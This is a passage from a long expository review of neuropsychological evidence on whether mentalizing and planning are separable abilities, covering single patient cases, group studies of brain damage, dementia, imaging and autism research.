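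The Six Elements test also depends on memory, and G.T.'s memory was very poor. After a delay, she recalled less of a short story than 99% of people her age. Bird and colleagues describe her problem as both planning and remembering to carry out intentions. If her problem was mostly with remembering, comparing B.M. and G.T. would be evidence that mentalizing is separable from remembering one's intentions, but weaker evidence that it is separable from choosing and ordering steps. G.T. did not take the Tower of London test, which would have helped to settle this because the balls and the target stay in view throughout.

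Her mentalizing tests, by contrast, made few demands on memory. The examiner read the stories about minds aloud while she followed a written copy, and reread them if she wished. During the faux pas test she could look back at the text as she answered. This help with memory was sensible if the aim was to measure mentalizing alone, but she may not have had it on the tests used for comparison.

The story sets differed too. B.M. was given 24 stories about minds, while G.T. was given a much smaller set about double bluffs, mistakes, persuasion and white lies, each worth up to two points. B.M. scored lowest on sarcasm and cartoons. G.T. was not tested on sarcasm and saw only two cartoons, informally, but she explained both. A perfect score also can't rule out a small decline.

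Neither team tested whether the gap between each patient's two abilities was unusually large, as Crawford's stricter criteria require. This hardly matters for B.M., whose sarcasm score was eight standard deviations below the controls' mean, while his Tower of London score was less than half a standard deviation below it. The gap can't be tested for G.T., because the controls for her planning and mentalizing tests were different people.

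B.M.'s psychiatric history raises another problem. People with schizophrenia often do badly on mentalizing tests, and he was taking a large dose of an antipsychotic drug. He had few active symptoms on formal rating scales, though he may have under-reported them. If the drug had slowed his thinking in general, it should also have lowered his executive scores, but his Stroop score was as high as the norms go. His psychiatric history leaves it unclear why he mentalized poorly. Fine and colleagues suggest that the amygdala damage may be unrelated, and that damage the scan missed or his isolation as a child could be the cause. Whatever the cause, his planning remained intact, which is enough to show that the two abilities are separable.

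The age at which each patient's brain was damaged matters more. G.T. had mentalized and planned normally for about sixty years, and had taught for her whole career without difficulty. Her case suggests that an adult who has already learned to mentalize can go on doing so after planning fails. B.M. probably never mentalized normally, so he did not lose that ability the way G.T. lost planning. His case suggests instead that a person can *learn* to plan normally despite poor mentalizing. However, Thomas and Karmiloff-Smith's objection applies to him, since he may have reached his normal scores by unusual means. Neither case shows whether a child who could not plan would learn to mentalize.

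That objection does not apply to G.T., but someone could argue that other parts of her brain had taken over mentalizing. Bird and colleagues think this unlikely because she first took the tests within 13 weeks of the stroke. They also point out that her other deficits were those doctors would expect from damage in these places, which makes it less likely that her brain was unusual to begin with.

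### Other patients with similar patterns

J.M. had the same pattern as B.M. but had developed normally. He had the frontal variant of frontotemporal dementia, a disease that damages the frontal lobes and changes behaviour and personality, often in middle age. Lough, Gregory and Hodges (2001), in *Dissociation of social cognition and executive function in frontal variant frontotemporal dementia*, report that he did very badly on mentalizing tests while his executive function was relatively intact. This is weaker evidence than B.M.'s 16 normal scores, and dementia spreads, so the pattern may not have lasted. Still, J.M.'s case suggests that the pattern can occur without abnormal development.

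*Anosognosia for theory of mind deficits* (2020) describes another patient, who was aware of his other symptoms but not of his difficulty with mentalizing. Pacella, Costamagna and colleagues appear to describe the same patient in *Anosognosia for Theory of Mind deficit*. A head injury had damaged the lower surface of his frontal lobes and parts of his temporal lobes on both sides. The 2020 paper also reviews earlier research and concludes that mentalizing deficits are independent of executive function. Cases like these can show that the two abilities are separable, but not that they are statistically independent. Lack of awareness may also affect how many such cases researchers find, since people who don't notice a problem are unlikely to ask for help with it.

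J.S., a 56-year-old electrical engineer, had a pattern more like G.T.'s, although his behaviour was much worse. After a head injury that damaged both frontal lobes, he became violent with little provocation. He once kept pushing another patient around in her wheelchair while she screamed in terror. Blair and Cipolotti (2000), in *Impaired social response reversal*, gave him the 24 Strange Stories about minds, and he got every one right. He failed card sorting, and in the Hayling test he could not stop himself giving the obvious word. He also did badly on a test that asks for sensible estimates, where he thought that a full pint of milk weighed seven pounds.

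The researchers also tested C.L.A., a man with motor neuron disease whose executive problems were at least as widespread as J.S.'s. He failed the Stroop test, which J.S. had passed, but like J.S. he got all 24 stories right, and he had never become aggressive. Both men had serious executive problems but no difficulty explaining why characters lie, joke or bluff. Their cases are good evidence that mentalizing can survive a breakdown of inhibition and set shifting, but only indirect evidence about planning, because neither man took a formal planning test. J.S. often left the hospital to wander about London with no clear purpose, which may reflect poor planning or merely boredom.

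The "normal mentalizing" these patients kept was the ability to reason about beliefs and intentions, and it did not always extend to emotions. Blair and Cipolotti read short stories to J.S. and asked what the main character would feel. He was right in 12 of the 14 stories about happiness and 12 of the 14 about sadness, but in only one of nine about fear, none of ten about anger and none of 20 about embarrassment. Ten healthy men averaged 8.8, 7.2 and 13.5 on these last three sets. G.T. had similar but far milder trouble with embarrassment.

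J.S.'s case also bears on B.M.'s, because a scan showed that J.S. had almost certainly damaged his left amygdala too. If adults needed the left amygdala to reason about beliefs, J.S. should have done badly on the stories. His perfect score fits another possibility that Fine and colleagues raise, that children need the amygdala to develop this ability but adults no longer need it to use it. But Bird and colleagues mention two patients with damage to both amygdalae who had trouble with the faux pas test, and J.S. may have relied on his undamaged right amygdala.

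### Two ways to fail a false-belief test

In all these cases, researchers treated mentalizing as one ability, but the Sally-Anne test requires both inhibition and working out what Sally believes. In *Seeing it my way* (2005), Samson, Apperly and colleagues designed two video tests to separate these requirements.

In the first, a man hides a green object in one of two boxes. A woman in the video sees which one, but the viewer does not. She leaves, and the man swaps the boxes. When she comes back, she tries to help the viewer find the object, but she points to the wrong box because she doesn't know about the swap. The viewer should choose the other box. To do this, the viewer must realise that she is mistaken, but doesn't have to suppress any knowledge of where the object is.

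The second test is closer to Sally-Anne. While the woman is out, the man moves the object to the other box as the viewer watches. The viewer must then say which box she will open first.

One patient, WBA, a man with a law degree, had had a stroke in the right frontal and temporal lobes. He got 11 out of 12 on the first test and 1 out of 12 on the second. Someone guessing would do that badly on the second test only about three times in a thousand, so he was consistently answering from his own knowledge. He scored 12 out of 12 on similar videos in which the object stayed where it was, which rules out poor memory. He noticed that he always went wrong when the woman was out of the room, but he could not say why.

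He made the same mistake in other situations. When the researchers asked him how a pattern of coloured circles looked to people on the other sides of a table, he almost always chose his own view, and after 20 questions he asked to stop because the task seemed too simple. In an imaginary football match, he judged the feelings and hopes of three other spectators, including one who supported the rival team. In 14 of his 15 mistakes, he attributed his own reaction to the other person.

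PF, a care worker, had had a stroke in the left temporo-parietal junction, a region towards the back of the brain where the temporal and parietal lobes meet. Samson, Apperly and Humphreys (2007), in *Error analyses reveal contrasting deficits in “theory of mind*, report that her scores on the same two tests were almost the reverse of WBA's:

| Test (12 trials) | WBA | PF |
|---|---|---|
| Viewer does not know where the object is | 11 | 2 |
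| Viewer knows where the object is | 1 | 11 |

The wording of the questions complicates this comparison. In the first test, the examiner asked only where the object was, and the viewer had to realise unprompted that the woman's belief mattered. In the second, the examiner asked directly what the woman would do. PF may have done better on the second test because the question reminded her to think about the woman.

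A test with two possible answers cannot show why someone chose the wrong one, so the researchers devised a test with three. In the test, a neighbour looks through a window and sees a person put a passport in a pizza box. After the neighbour walks away, the person replaces the passport with scissors. The participant must say what the neighbour thinks is in the box. The correct answer is the passport. A participant who cannot suppress their own knowledge should answer scissors. A participant who knows that the neighbour's view differs from their own, but cannot work out what it is, may rely on the box's label and answer pizza.

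WBA got only 2 of the 16 false-belief trials right, and in every error he chose what he himself knew to be in the box. He made no mistakes when the neighbour had seen the change, so that his own knowledge gave the right answer. All but one of PF's errors were of the "pizza" kind, and she made some even when the neighbour had stood at the window the whole time. Her errors stopped halfway through the test, although nobody had told her how she was doing. Samson and colleagues conclude that she still knew how people form beliefs but at first had trouble using that knowledge. They also consider a less social explanation, that the picture on the box distracted her.

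Both patients also had executive problems. PF did worse than WBA on one test of inhibition and better on another, so differences in overall inhibition do not explain why only WBA answered from his own viewpoint. Samson and colleagues leave open whether taking another person's perspective depends on specifically social processes or on particular combinations of executive abilities that the standard tests don't measure. They report no planning scores for either patient, so these cases cannot show whether planning is separable from mentalizing.

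WBA's results matter for that question in another way, because on an ordinary false-belief test he would have looked like someone who did not understand beliefs. Any patient who fails Sally-Anne and has poor inhibition may have the same problem as WBA. B.M. almost certainly did not, since he did better than every control on the Hayling test and passed Sally-Anne. G.T. and J.S. are harder to judge, because both failed the Hayling test but did perfectly on stories about minds. Those stories asked them to explain why a character said something, and no obvious answer from their own point of view competed with the right one. They might have found it much harder to predict where the woman in the video would look.

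## What groups of patients with brain damage show

Researchers wrote about B.M. and G.T. because their cases were unusual, so those cases can't show how often brain damage impairs only one of mentalizing and planning. Studies of whole groups of patients can, but very few measured planning, so most are evidence about executive function in general. The 2018 review *On the relation between theory of mind and executive functioning*, by Wade, Prime and colleagues, covers research on the brain and largely leaves planning out of executive function, concentrating on working memory, inhibition, flexibility and self-monitoring.

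### How often the two deficits occur together

Aboulafia-Brakha, Christe and colleagues (2011), in *Theory of mind tasks and executive functions*, reviewed 24 articles on groups of patients with strokes, head injuries, dementia, epilepsy and other acquired conditions. They looked at inhibition, set shifting, the updating of working memory, and access to information in long-term memory, but not at planning. Wade and colleagues give the percentages for the first three cells of this table, and the fourth is what remains:

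| | Executive function impaired | Executive function preserved |
|---|---|---|
| Mentalizing impaired | 64% | 13% |
| Mentalizing preserved | 16% | 7% |

Aboulafia-Brakha and colleagues conclude that the two abilities are closely associated but cannot be a single function. The percentages alone are poor evidence of a close association. Mentalizing was impaired in 77% of cases and executive function in 80%. If the two deficits were independent, we would still expect both in 62% of cases (77% of 80%), which is almost the figure in the table. Brain damage serious enough for a patient to be included in a study usually lowers both scores.

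The two mixed patterns are about equally common, which by Plunkett and Bandelow's reasoning slightly favours separate systems. But the review counted groups, not individual patients. Suppose ten patients in a group of 20 have lost only mentalizing and the other ten only executive function. Both averages will be low, so the group will count as impaired on both, although every patient shows a dissociation. The 64% could therefore include many patients like B.M. and G.T., or none.

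The review also found that first-order false-belief tests and Happé's stories were less sensitive to brain damage than other mentalizing tests. This weakens the evidence from some of the single cases, because J.S. and C.L.A., who had serious executive problems, were shown to mentalize well using Happé's stories, as was G.T. in part. A more sensitive test might have revealed a deficit.

### Damage to the frontal lobes

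Wade and colleagues describe a study by Rowe, Bullock and colleagues (2001) of 31 patients with damage to one frontal lobe. As a group, the patients did worse than healthy people on first- and second-order false-belief stories and on a broad set of executive tests. Yet their executive problems did not explain their trouble with the stories. The two abilities may depend on different parts of the frontal lobes, and the damage may often have affected both parts.

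In another study in the same review, Apperly, Samson and colleagues (2004) found a different result. Poor working memory, inhibition and set shifting largely accounted for errors about false beliefs in patients with prefrontal damage, but the errors were independent of executive function in patients with damage to the temporo-parietal junction. WBA and PF, the two patients who failed false-belief tests in opposite ways, fit this division quite well.

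The side of the damage may matter too. Griffin (2006) describes a study in which Happé and colleagues gave cartoons and short stories to people with damage to the right or left half of the brain. Only those with right-sided damage had particular difficulty with the items about minds, even though those with left-sided damage had aphasia, a disorder of language. But Griffin notes that Rowe's patients had some difficulty whichever frontal lobe was damaged.

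Stuss, Gallup and Alexander (2001), in *The frontal lobes are necessary for ‘theory of mind’*, tested whether patients could tell that someone was trying to deceive them. They compared 19 patients with frontal damage and 13 with damage elsewhere to 14 healthy people. The examiner hid a 25-cent coin under one of two cups behind a curtain while an assistant watched. The examiner then opened the curtain, and the assistant always pointed to the empty cup. Patients who chose the other cup kept the coin; otherwise the assistant got it. The game ended after five correct choices in a row or after 14 rounds.

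Five of the seven patients with damage to both frontal lobes made abnormally many mistakes. Four of the 13 with damage outside the frontal lobes also did, but none of the 12 with damage to only one frontal lobe. Mistakes were most closely related to damage on the inner surface of the right frontal lobe.

In another task, two assistants pointed to different cups, but only one of them had sat with a view of the examiner hiding a ball. Two of the four patients with damage only to the right frontal lobe did badly on this task, though all four had no trouble with the deceptive assistant. Stuss and colleagues suggest that working out what someone can see and detecting deception rely on different frontal regions, but four patients are weak evidence for this.

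A patient could also win the coins without thinking about deception, by learning that the cup the assistant points to is always empty. Stuss and colleagues reply that learning to choose the other cup requires inferring that the assistant is deceptive, but people can learn to go the opposite way from a broken signpost without inferring any deception. The order of the tasks is also a problem, because patients met the deceptive assistant last, after tasks in which the assistant who had seen the ball pointed to the right cup. Those who did badly may have had trouble dropping the rule they had learned, which was to trust the person who had seen the ball. The background tests covered vocabulary, word fluency and memory, but not planning, so the study can't show whether the patients who were deceived also planned badly.

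### A strategic game after medial prefrontal damage

G.T.'s stroke damaged the medial prefrontal cortex, the inner surface of the front of the brain. Hsieh, Konovalov and colleagues (2026), in *Preserved higher-order mentalising during strategic interactions after medial prefrontal cortex damage*, tested 33 patients with damage to this region, 16 with damage elsewhere and 73 healthy people. Instead of answering questions about stories, they played 150 rounds of an inspection game, in which an employee chooses whether to work or shirk and an employer chooses whether to inspect. Everyone took the part of the employee and earned these points:

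| | Employer inspects | Employer does not inspect |
|---|---|---|
| Employee works | 50 | 0 |
| Employee shirks | 0 | 50 |

The employer earned points in the two cases where the employee got nothing. The employee therefore wanted to work only when the employer was going to inspect, and the employer wanted to inspect only when the employee was going to shirk. If p is the probability that the employer will *not* inspect, then

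advantage of working = 50 × (1 − p) − 50 × p = 50 − 100p

An employee should work when p is below one half and shirk when it is above.

The simpler way to estimate p is to track the employer's habits, which game theorists call fictitious play. After each round, the player moves p towards what the employer has just done. A more sophisticated player also considers what the employer has learned from watching the employee, and chooses with that in mind. Hsieh and colleagues call this influence play and treat it as higher-order mentalizing, because it involves a belief about the other player's beliefs. Their model combines both:

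new p = old p + η × (surprise at the employer's choice) + κ × (correction for what the employer now expects)

Suppose p is 0.5, η is 0.3, the employee works and the employer inspects. An employee who only tracks habits lowers p to 0.35 and works again, because working is now worth 15 points more than shirking. An employee who thinks about the employer's beliefs realises that the employer has just seen them work, will expect them to keep working, and so has less reason to inspect. If this correction raises p by 0.2, to 0.55, shirking becomes the better choice. κ measures how much a player reasons this way, and a κ of zero means that the player only tracks habits.

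Participants briefly met a confederate posing as another participant and believed they were playing against that person. The employer was actually a computer program, with settings taken from the average play of people in an earlier study. The program tracked the employee's choices, allowed for what the employee might expect, and added some randomness. No participant reported suspecting that their opponent was a computer.

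The three groups earned about the same. The data were eight times more probable if average earnings were the same across groups than if they differed. Equal earnings alone would prove little, because someone choosing at random would be right in about half the rounds whatever the employer did. But the groups also had similar values of κ, and here the data favoured no difference by about nine to one. Players with a higher κ tended to earn more (correlation 0.52), so κ measured something useful in the game. Patients with medial prefrontal damage also reported trying to influence the other player about as much as the other groups did.

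The evidence that any particular patient mentalized is much weaker. The researchers compared their influence play model with others, using a score that penalises extra parameters and is lower for better models. Their model averaged 306.3, while a model in which players repeat whatever has earned them points, without thinking about the employer, averaged 307.4. The two models are hard to tell apart for a typical player, so the evidence for mentalizing comes from the pooled data.

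The patients with medial prefrontal damage took about a quarter of a second longer to choose than either of the other groups, even after the researchers allowed for general cognitive ability and processing speed. To find out why, Hsieh and colleagues used a model in which a person accumulates evidence for each option and responds when the evidence for one reaches a threshold. These patients had a higher threshold than healthy people, which suggests they were more cautious. The comparison of their thresholds with those of the other patients was inconclusive.

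The patients' slow, cautious choices were not failures of planning, because they chose as well as everyone else and each round required only one choice. Hsieh and colleagues contrast their result with the poor multi-step planning that other researchers have found after medial prefrontal damage, but they did not test these patients' planning. Their study therefore confirms only part of one half of the double dissociation. It shows that good mentalizing like G.T.'s is common after damage to this region, but not whether the same people planned badly or whether patients like B.M. are common.

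The study and G.T.'s case complement each other as evidence of spared mentalizing. The study included many more patients, and the results were similar among the 17 with at least some damage on both sides. But their injuries were small, averaging just over two cubic centimetres, and at least two years old, which gave other regions time to take over. G.T. had much more extensive damage and much less time to recover before her first tests.

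### Parkinson's disease and dementia

Other patient groups give more reason to think mentalizing depends on executive function. Costa, Peppe and colleagues (2013), in *Parkinsonian Patients with Deficits in the Dysexecutive Spectrum*, divided 30 people with Parkinson's disease into 15 who did poorly on executive tests and 15 who did normally. None had dementia. The patients with executive deficits did worse on every question of the faux pas test than both the other patients and 30 healthy people. The other patients did as well as the healthy group. In this study, then, Parkinson's disease left mentalizing intact only when executive function was also intact.

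We would expect this pattern if mentalizing required executive function. We would also expect it if the disease had spread further in the 15 patients with executive deficits and damaged both abilities, or if the faux pas test itself required executive function. Costa and colleagues grouped the patients by general executive performance, so their result doesn't link mentalizing to planning in particular.

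Evidence on which deficit comes first is mixed. Wade and colleagues cite a study in which executive problems seemed to contribute to the loss of second-order false-belief understanding in Alzheimer's disease. In another study they cite, people who did badly on a mentalizing test were at greater risk of executive decline and frontotemporal dementia two years later.

Larger studies of frontotemporal dementia give conflicting impressions of how typical J.M.'s combination of poor mentalizing and fairly good executive function was. *In two minds* (Bertoux, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2016) grouped tests by how similarly scores varied across 46 patients. Eight executive measures, none of them of planning, formed a cluster separate from the faux pas test. But when the researchers split the faux pas score into parts, empathy and understanding of intentions varied with some executive measures, such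 as working memory.

Weise, Engel and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting neural correlates of theory of mind and executive functions*, found more overlap in a study of 103 patients. Their mentalizing test was Reading the Mind in the Eyes, in which people see a photograph of someone's eyes and choose which of four descriptions fits that person's state of mind. Scores correlated 0.49 with the number of animals a patient could name in a minute and 0.46 with the number of different patterns a patient could draw by joining dots. The correlation with the Stroop test was only 0.21 and was not statistically significant. This study also did not include a planning test.

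These results conflict less than they seem to. A correlation of 0.49 means that one score accounts for about a quarter of the variation in the other, so many patients could still do well on only one. Executive tests can correlate with a mentalizing test and still correlate more closely with each other, which would put them in a separate cluster. In the terms used earlier, the abilities may be separable without being statistically independent. Some of the correlation may also come from vocabulary, which is needed both to name animals and to choose a word for an expression, and from disease severity, since patients with more advanced dementia tend to do worse at everything. Weise and colleagues adjusted these correlations for age and sex but not for disease severity.

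The brain scans in the same study suggest that the two abilities depend partly on different regions. Poor scores on the eyes test went with shrinkage of the temporal lobes, the insula (a region folded beneath the frontal and temporal lobes) and parts of the prefrontal cortex. Poor executive scores went mainly with prefrontal shrinkage. When the researchers adjusted for the two executive tests most closely related to the eyes test, poor eyes test scores were most clearly linked to shrinkage at the tip of the left temporal lobe.

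### How much general intelligence explains

Patients may also do badly at both mentalizing and executive tests because they have lost some general intelligence. *Executive function and fluid intelligence after frontal lobe lesions* (Roca, Parr and colleagues, 2010) tested this by measuring fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The 44 patients with frontal damage averaged 91 on a timed test of shape puzzles, while healthy people of similar age and estimated earlier IQ averaged 104. The researchers then asked whether patients still did worse on other tests than healthy people with the same fluid intelligence.

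The Hotel task, one of those tests, is closer to planning than anything else in the group studies. People have 15 minutes to try five jobs, such as sorting coins and proofreading, each of which would take longer than that to finish. They should spend about three minutes on each job. The score is the total number of seconds by which their times on the five jobs differ from this ideal, so someone who never left the first job would score 1,440. Like the Six Elements test, on which G.T. did so badly, the task requires people to divide their time without reminders.

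The table gives average scores. The researchers had card sorting and word fluency data from nearly all the patients, and data on the other tests from a subgroup of up to 21.

| Test | Patients | Healthy people | Deficit remains after adjustment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card sorting (errors) | 12.9 | 8.0 | No |
| Word fluency (words) | 34.1 | 42.1 | No |
| Hotel task (seconds from ideal) | 585 | 319 | Yes |
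| Hayling test, short version (out of 6) | 3.9 | 5.0 | Yes |
| Faux pas test (out of 20) | 17.5 | 19.1 | Yes |

Fluid intelligence fully explained the patients' poor card sorting, so if a study finds that mentalizing is related to card sorting, both may simply reflect general intelligence. But fluid intelligence did not explain the patients' trouble with the Hotel task or the faux pas test, so they had also lost something more specific that each of these tests requires.

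It is less clear whether they had lost the same ability in both cases. Roca and colleagues took the five tests on which a deficit remained (the three in the table, a test of inhibition and a test of interpreting proverbs) and calculated how far each person scored above or below the level expected from their fluid intelligence. Across patients and healthy people together, these leftover scores correlated positively for every pair of tests, with a median correlation of 0.30. Among the patients alone, the median was only 0.14, and three of the ten pairs correlated negatively. So the patients who organised their time worst did not reliably miss the most faux pas, though a moderate link could easily go undetected with so few patients. Larger leftover deficits went with more damage at the front of the right frontal lobe, which could mean that the tests share one ability or that they use several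 abilities that depend on neighbouring areas.

Other researchers dispute which deficits general intelligence explains. In *The Influence of Fluid Intelligence, Executive Functions and Premorbid Intelligence on Memory*, patients with frontal damage still did worse than healthy people on word fluency and the Stroop test after a similar adjustment for fluid intelligence. *Fluency and rule breaking behaviour in the frontal cortex* also concludes that fluency is not reducible to fluid intelligence. The finding about the Hotel task has held up better. In *Fluid intelligence and naturalistic task impairments after focal brain lesions*, Smith, Pinasco and colleagues (2022) gave 32 patients with damage in various parts of the brain a version of the task with three jobs and a nine-minute limit. Loss of fluid intelligence again did not explain their poor scores.

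Smith and colleagues also gave the patients a test of task switching after long delays and one of judgement in imagined everyday situations. As a group, the patients did badly on all three tests, but a patient who did badly on one did not necessarily do badly on the others, and no single region was responsible. The researchers suggest that almost any brain injury can disrupt performance on lifelike tasks because these tasks combine so many abilities. If so, G.T.'s failure on the Six Elements test may not mean that she had lost a distinct planning ability.

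The same study offers one small piece of evidence that organising one's time does not depend on mentalizing. The amount of damage to the default mode network did not explain which patients did badly on the Hotel task. This network, a set of connected regions often more active at rest than during a task, overlaps heavily with the regions that imaging studies link to mentalizing.

### Brain imaging

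In healthy adults, thinking about other people's beliefs consistently activates the temporo-parietal junction on both sides, the medial prefrontal cortex, the precuneus (on the inner surface towards the back of the brain) and parts of the temporal lobes. Executive tasks more often activate the outer surface of the prefrontal cortex, the anterior cingulate cortex and parts of the parietal lobes. Wade and colleagues conclude from this research that the two abilities rely on brain networks that overlap only partly.

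The most useful studies gave the same people both kinds of task with closely matched materials. Saxe, Schulz and Jiang (2006), as described by Wade and colleagues, compared reasoning about false beliefs with applying an arbitrary rule to the same stimuli. Both tasks activated several regions, including the medial prefrontal cortex, but only the false-belief task activated the right temporo-parietal junction. Rothmayr and colleagues (2011) compared false-belief reasoning with inhibition and found that both activated the right temporo-parietal junction, although each also activated regions of its own. This disputed region seems to matter for strategic mentalizing. Hill and colleagues (2017), cited by Hsieh and colleagues, used magnetic pulses to interfere with brain activity during the inspection game, and their results pointed to the right temporo-parietal junction as the core region for influence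 play.

Brain imaging can show that a region is active during a task, but not that the region is necessary for it. The medial prefrontal cortex is one of the regions that imaging studies most often link to mentalizing, yet the patients with damage there played the inspection game as well as anyone else.

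## Mentalizing and planning in autism

Most group studies of brain damage did not test planning. Autism research partly fills this gap, because several teams have given the same autistic children both false-belief and planning tests. Autism also begins early in life, so these studies provide evidence about how the two abilities develop, unlike the case of G.T., who had a stroke at 62.

### The claim of a selective mentalizing deficit

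In *Does the autistic child have a "theory of mind"?* (1985), the psychologists Simon Baron-Cohen, Alan Leslie and Uta Frith gave the Sally-Anne test to three groups of children. The autistic children were almost 12 on average, with the verbal ability of a typical five-and-a-half-year-old. The children with Down syndrome were about 11, with the verbal ability of a typical three-year-old. The typical children were about four and a half.

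| Group | Children tested | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Autistic | 20 | 4 (20%) |
| Down syndrome | 14 | 12 (86%) |
| Typical | 27 | 23 (85%) |

Every child correctly answered the control questions about where the marble was and where it had started. The children with Down syndrome usually passed despite having weaker language than the autistic children, so neither poor language nor a general learning disability seemed to explain why the autistic children failed. Baron-Cohen and his colleagues concluded that autism involves a specific deficit in understanding other people's beliefs.

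But all 16 autistic children who failed pointed to where the marble really was. WBA, the stroke patient who could not set aside his own knowledge, made the same mistake, so weak inhibition could explain the result too. Researchers tried to rule this out with a false-photograph test. Someone photographs a toy and then moves it, and the child has to say where the toy is in the photograph. The child must again ignore where the toy is now, but doesn't have to consider anyone's beliefs. *Links Between Theory of Mind and Executive Function in Young Children*, by the psychologist Elizabeth Pellicano (2007), cites two studies in which autistic children passed this test, along with later work that disputes the comparison.

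### How large the planning deficit is

A rival finding came in 1991, when Sally Ozonoff, Bruce Pennington and Sally Rogers compared 23 autistic children and adolescents, with an average age of 12, to 20 others of similar age and verbal ability. According to Pellicano, 96% of the autistic group scored below the comparison group's average on tests of planning and set shifting. The figures were 52% for first-order false-belief tests and 87% for second-order ones. Ozonoff and her colleagues concluded that executive deficits were primary in autism, and suggested that mentalizing deficits often accompany them only because the two abilities depend on neighbouring parts of the prefrontal cortex.

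Their definition of a deficit was very lenient, since it included any score below the comparison group's average. If scores are spread evenly around that average, half of the comparison group would also count as impaired, so 52% is hardly evidence of a problem with first-order beliefs. The 96% is much stronger evidence of a deficit.

Tower tests soon became the standard evidence for executive problems in autism. Joseph (2005) called them the most robust evidence and wrote that autistic people had consistently done badly on them. Later studies were less consistent. *Planning Skills in Autism Spectrum Disorder Across the Lifespan* (Olde Dubbelink and Geurts, 2017) pooled 50 planning studies of 1,755 autistic and 1,642 non-autistic people. The autistic groups scored 0.52 standard deviations lower on average, or 0.37 lower after correcting for the fact that studies that find a difference are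 more likely to be published.

If scores are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, a gap of 0.37 standard deviations puts about 26% of autistic people more than one standard deviation below the non-autistic average, compared with 16% of non-autistic people. On this estimate, autistic people plan somewhat worse on average, but most plan within the normal range.

Results varied widely between studies. The autistic group scored more than two standard deviations below the comparison group in one study and half a standard deviation above it in another. It did better in six of the 50 studies. Only one study used the Six Elements test, which G.T. failed, and in it 18 autistic adolescents scored 0.85 standard deviations below a comparison group of 18. Age, IQ and the type of test did not explain the variation, although Olde Dubbelink and Geurts caution that publication bias makes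 this hard to judge.

A later meta-analysis, *Are Executive Dysfunctions Relevant for the Autism-Specific Cognitive Profile?* (2022), found a gap of 0.81 standard deviations in both planning (13 studies) and mentalizing (24 studies). Some of the studies reported suspiciously large differences, which may have been errors. Excluding every study with a gap larger than one standard deviation reduced the figures to 0.44 for planning and 0.51 for mentalizing. Dropping the largest results always lowers an average, so the true gaps may lie somewhere in between, but the two deficits are about the same size with or without those studies.

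Planning results in young children depend heavily on the test used. *Executive function profiles of preschool children with autism spectrum disorder*, a systematic review, lists three studies in which autistic preschoolers did clearly worse on the Tower of London. The review found no difference with a tower test adapted for that age or a simpler planning test. For adults, *Slow but Steady* (2025) concludes that autism does not necessarily imply a basic executive problem, but the paper focuses on inhibition, flexibility and working memory rather than planning.

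### A dissociation in one direction

Group averages can't show whether the same children have both deficits. Pellicano studied this question in 30 autistic and 40 typical children. Both groups averaged about five and a half years old and had similar vocabularies and nonverbal IQs.

All the children took three kinds of false-belief test. In one, they found that a sweet tube held pencils, then had to say what a puppet who had not looked inside would expect to find. The other two were a version of the Sally-Anne test and a second-order test using the same story. The second-order test was too hard for nearly all the children, but leaving it out did not change the results.

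Two of the four executive tests measured planning. One was a Tower of London with problems of up to four moves, and the other was a set of pencil mazes. The third test measured set shifting. Children used the examiner's feedback to work out which cards a teddy bear liked, and the rule changed with each new teddy. The fourth was a hand game in which children had to point a finger when the examiner made a fist, and make a fist when she pointed. This requires remembering the rule and inhibiting the urge to copy.

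The autistic children did worse than the typical children on first-order false-belief tests and on every executive test except the mazes. On the Tower of London, they solved an average of 6.6 out of 16 problems in the fewest possible moves, while the typical children solved 9.3. On the mazes, they scored 14.5 out of 26, while the typical children scored 15.4.

The next table gives the correlation between each executive test and the combined mentalizing score. The adjusted figures control for age, vocabulary and nonverbal ability.

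| Executive test | Autistic | Autistic, adjusted | Typical | Typical, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of London | 0.47 | 0.16 | 0.56 | 0.35 |
| Mazes | 0.54 | 0.37 | 0.35 | −0.10 |
| Card sorting | 0.63 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Hand game | 0.49 | 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.20 |

After adjustment, only the correlations with card sorting in the autistic group and with the Tower of London in the typical group were statistically significant. In the autistic group, adjustment removed most of the link with the Tower of London. The mazes correlation of 0.37 narrowly missed significance, so a modest link with planning is still quite possible.

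Pellicano then counted how many autistic children had each combination of strengths and weaknesses. She called a child impaired if they scored more than one standard deviation below the average for typical children, a much stricter criterion than the 1991 definition.

| Pattern among 30 autistic children | All four executive tests combined | Tower of London only |
|---|---|---|
| Both abilities impaired | 12 | 13 |
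| Only mentalizing impaired | 8 | 7 |
| Only executive function or planning impaired | 0 | 0 |
| Neither impaired | 10 | 10 |

So some children mentalized badly and planned normally, but none did the reverse. Pellicano found the same one-way dissociation with card sorting and the hand game, and with two other definitions of impairment.

Of the whole group, 43% were poor planners. If planning and mentalizing were unrelated in these children, about four of the ten good mentalizers would have been poor planners too. None were, which would happen by chance less than once in a thousand times, so the two abilities were not statistically independent.

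The empty row, for children who mentalize well but plan poorly, also suggests that executive function comes before mentalizing. Seven children planned normally but did not mentalize well, so adequate planning is not enough for mentalizing. But if children need executive function to learn to mentalize, as the psychologist James Russell argued, nobody should mentalize well without it. If executive function instead depended on theory of mind, as Perner argued, there should have been children in the empty row and none in the row above it. Pellicano also argues against Frye and Zelazo's view that both kinds of test draw on one ability to follow nested rules. If they did, measurement error should have put a few children in both mixed rows.

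A strict order is much harder to establish than an association, especially here, because only ten children mentalized normally. If those ten had planned as well as typical children, we would expect 1.6 of them to fall below the cutoff, but about one time in six none would. Even if a quarter of all autistic children with good mentalizing planned badly, a sample of ten would include none of them about one time in 18.

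Language complicates the result too. The ten children with neither impairment had an average verbal IQ of 111, while the other two groups averaged about 95. Good language may have helped them with both kinds of test, though it can't fully explain the result, because executive scores still accounted for another 14% of the variation in mentalizing after Pellicano controlled for verbal IQ. But her sample included no good mentalizers with weak language, who might have shown the missing pattern.

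Shallice's argument about difficulty also applies here, since the mentalizing tests may have been harder. Pellicano thinks this unlikely because scores on the two sets of tests varied to a similar degree and neither set was far too easy or too hard. This evidence supports Pellicano's view but does not show that the tests were equally demanding for autistic children.

### Following the same children over time

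A longitudinal study should be better at showing the order in which the two abilities develop. Pellicano followed a group of young autistic children for three years, but she reported opposite results on two occasions.

Pellicano's 2008 conference abstract, *Investigating the cognitive phenotype of autism*, describes 38 autistic and 31 typical children. In that analysis, early mentalizing predicted later executive function, but early executive function did not predict later mentalizing. Her 2010 paper, *Individual differences in executive function and central coherence predict developmental changes*, reported on 37 autistic children. Their early executive function predicted how much their mentalizing changed, but their early mentalizing did not predict later executive function.

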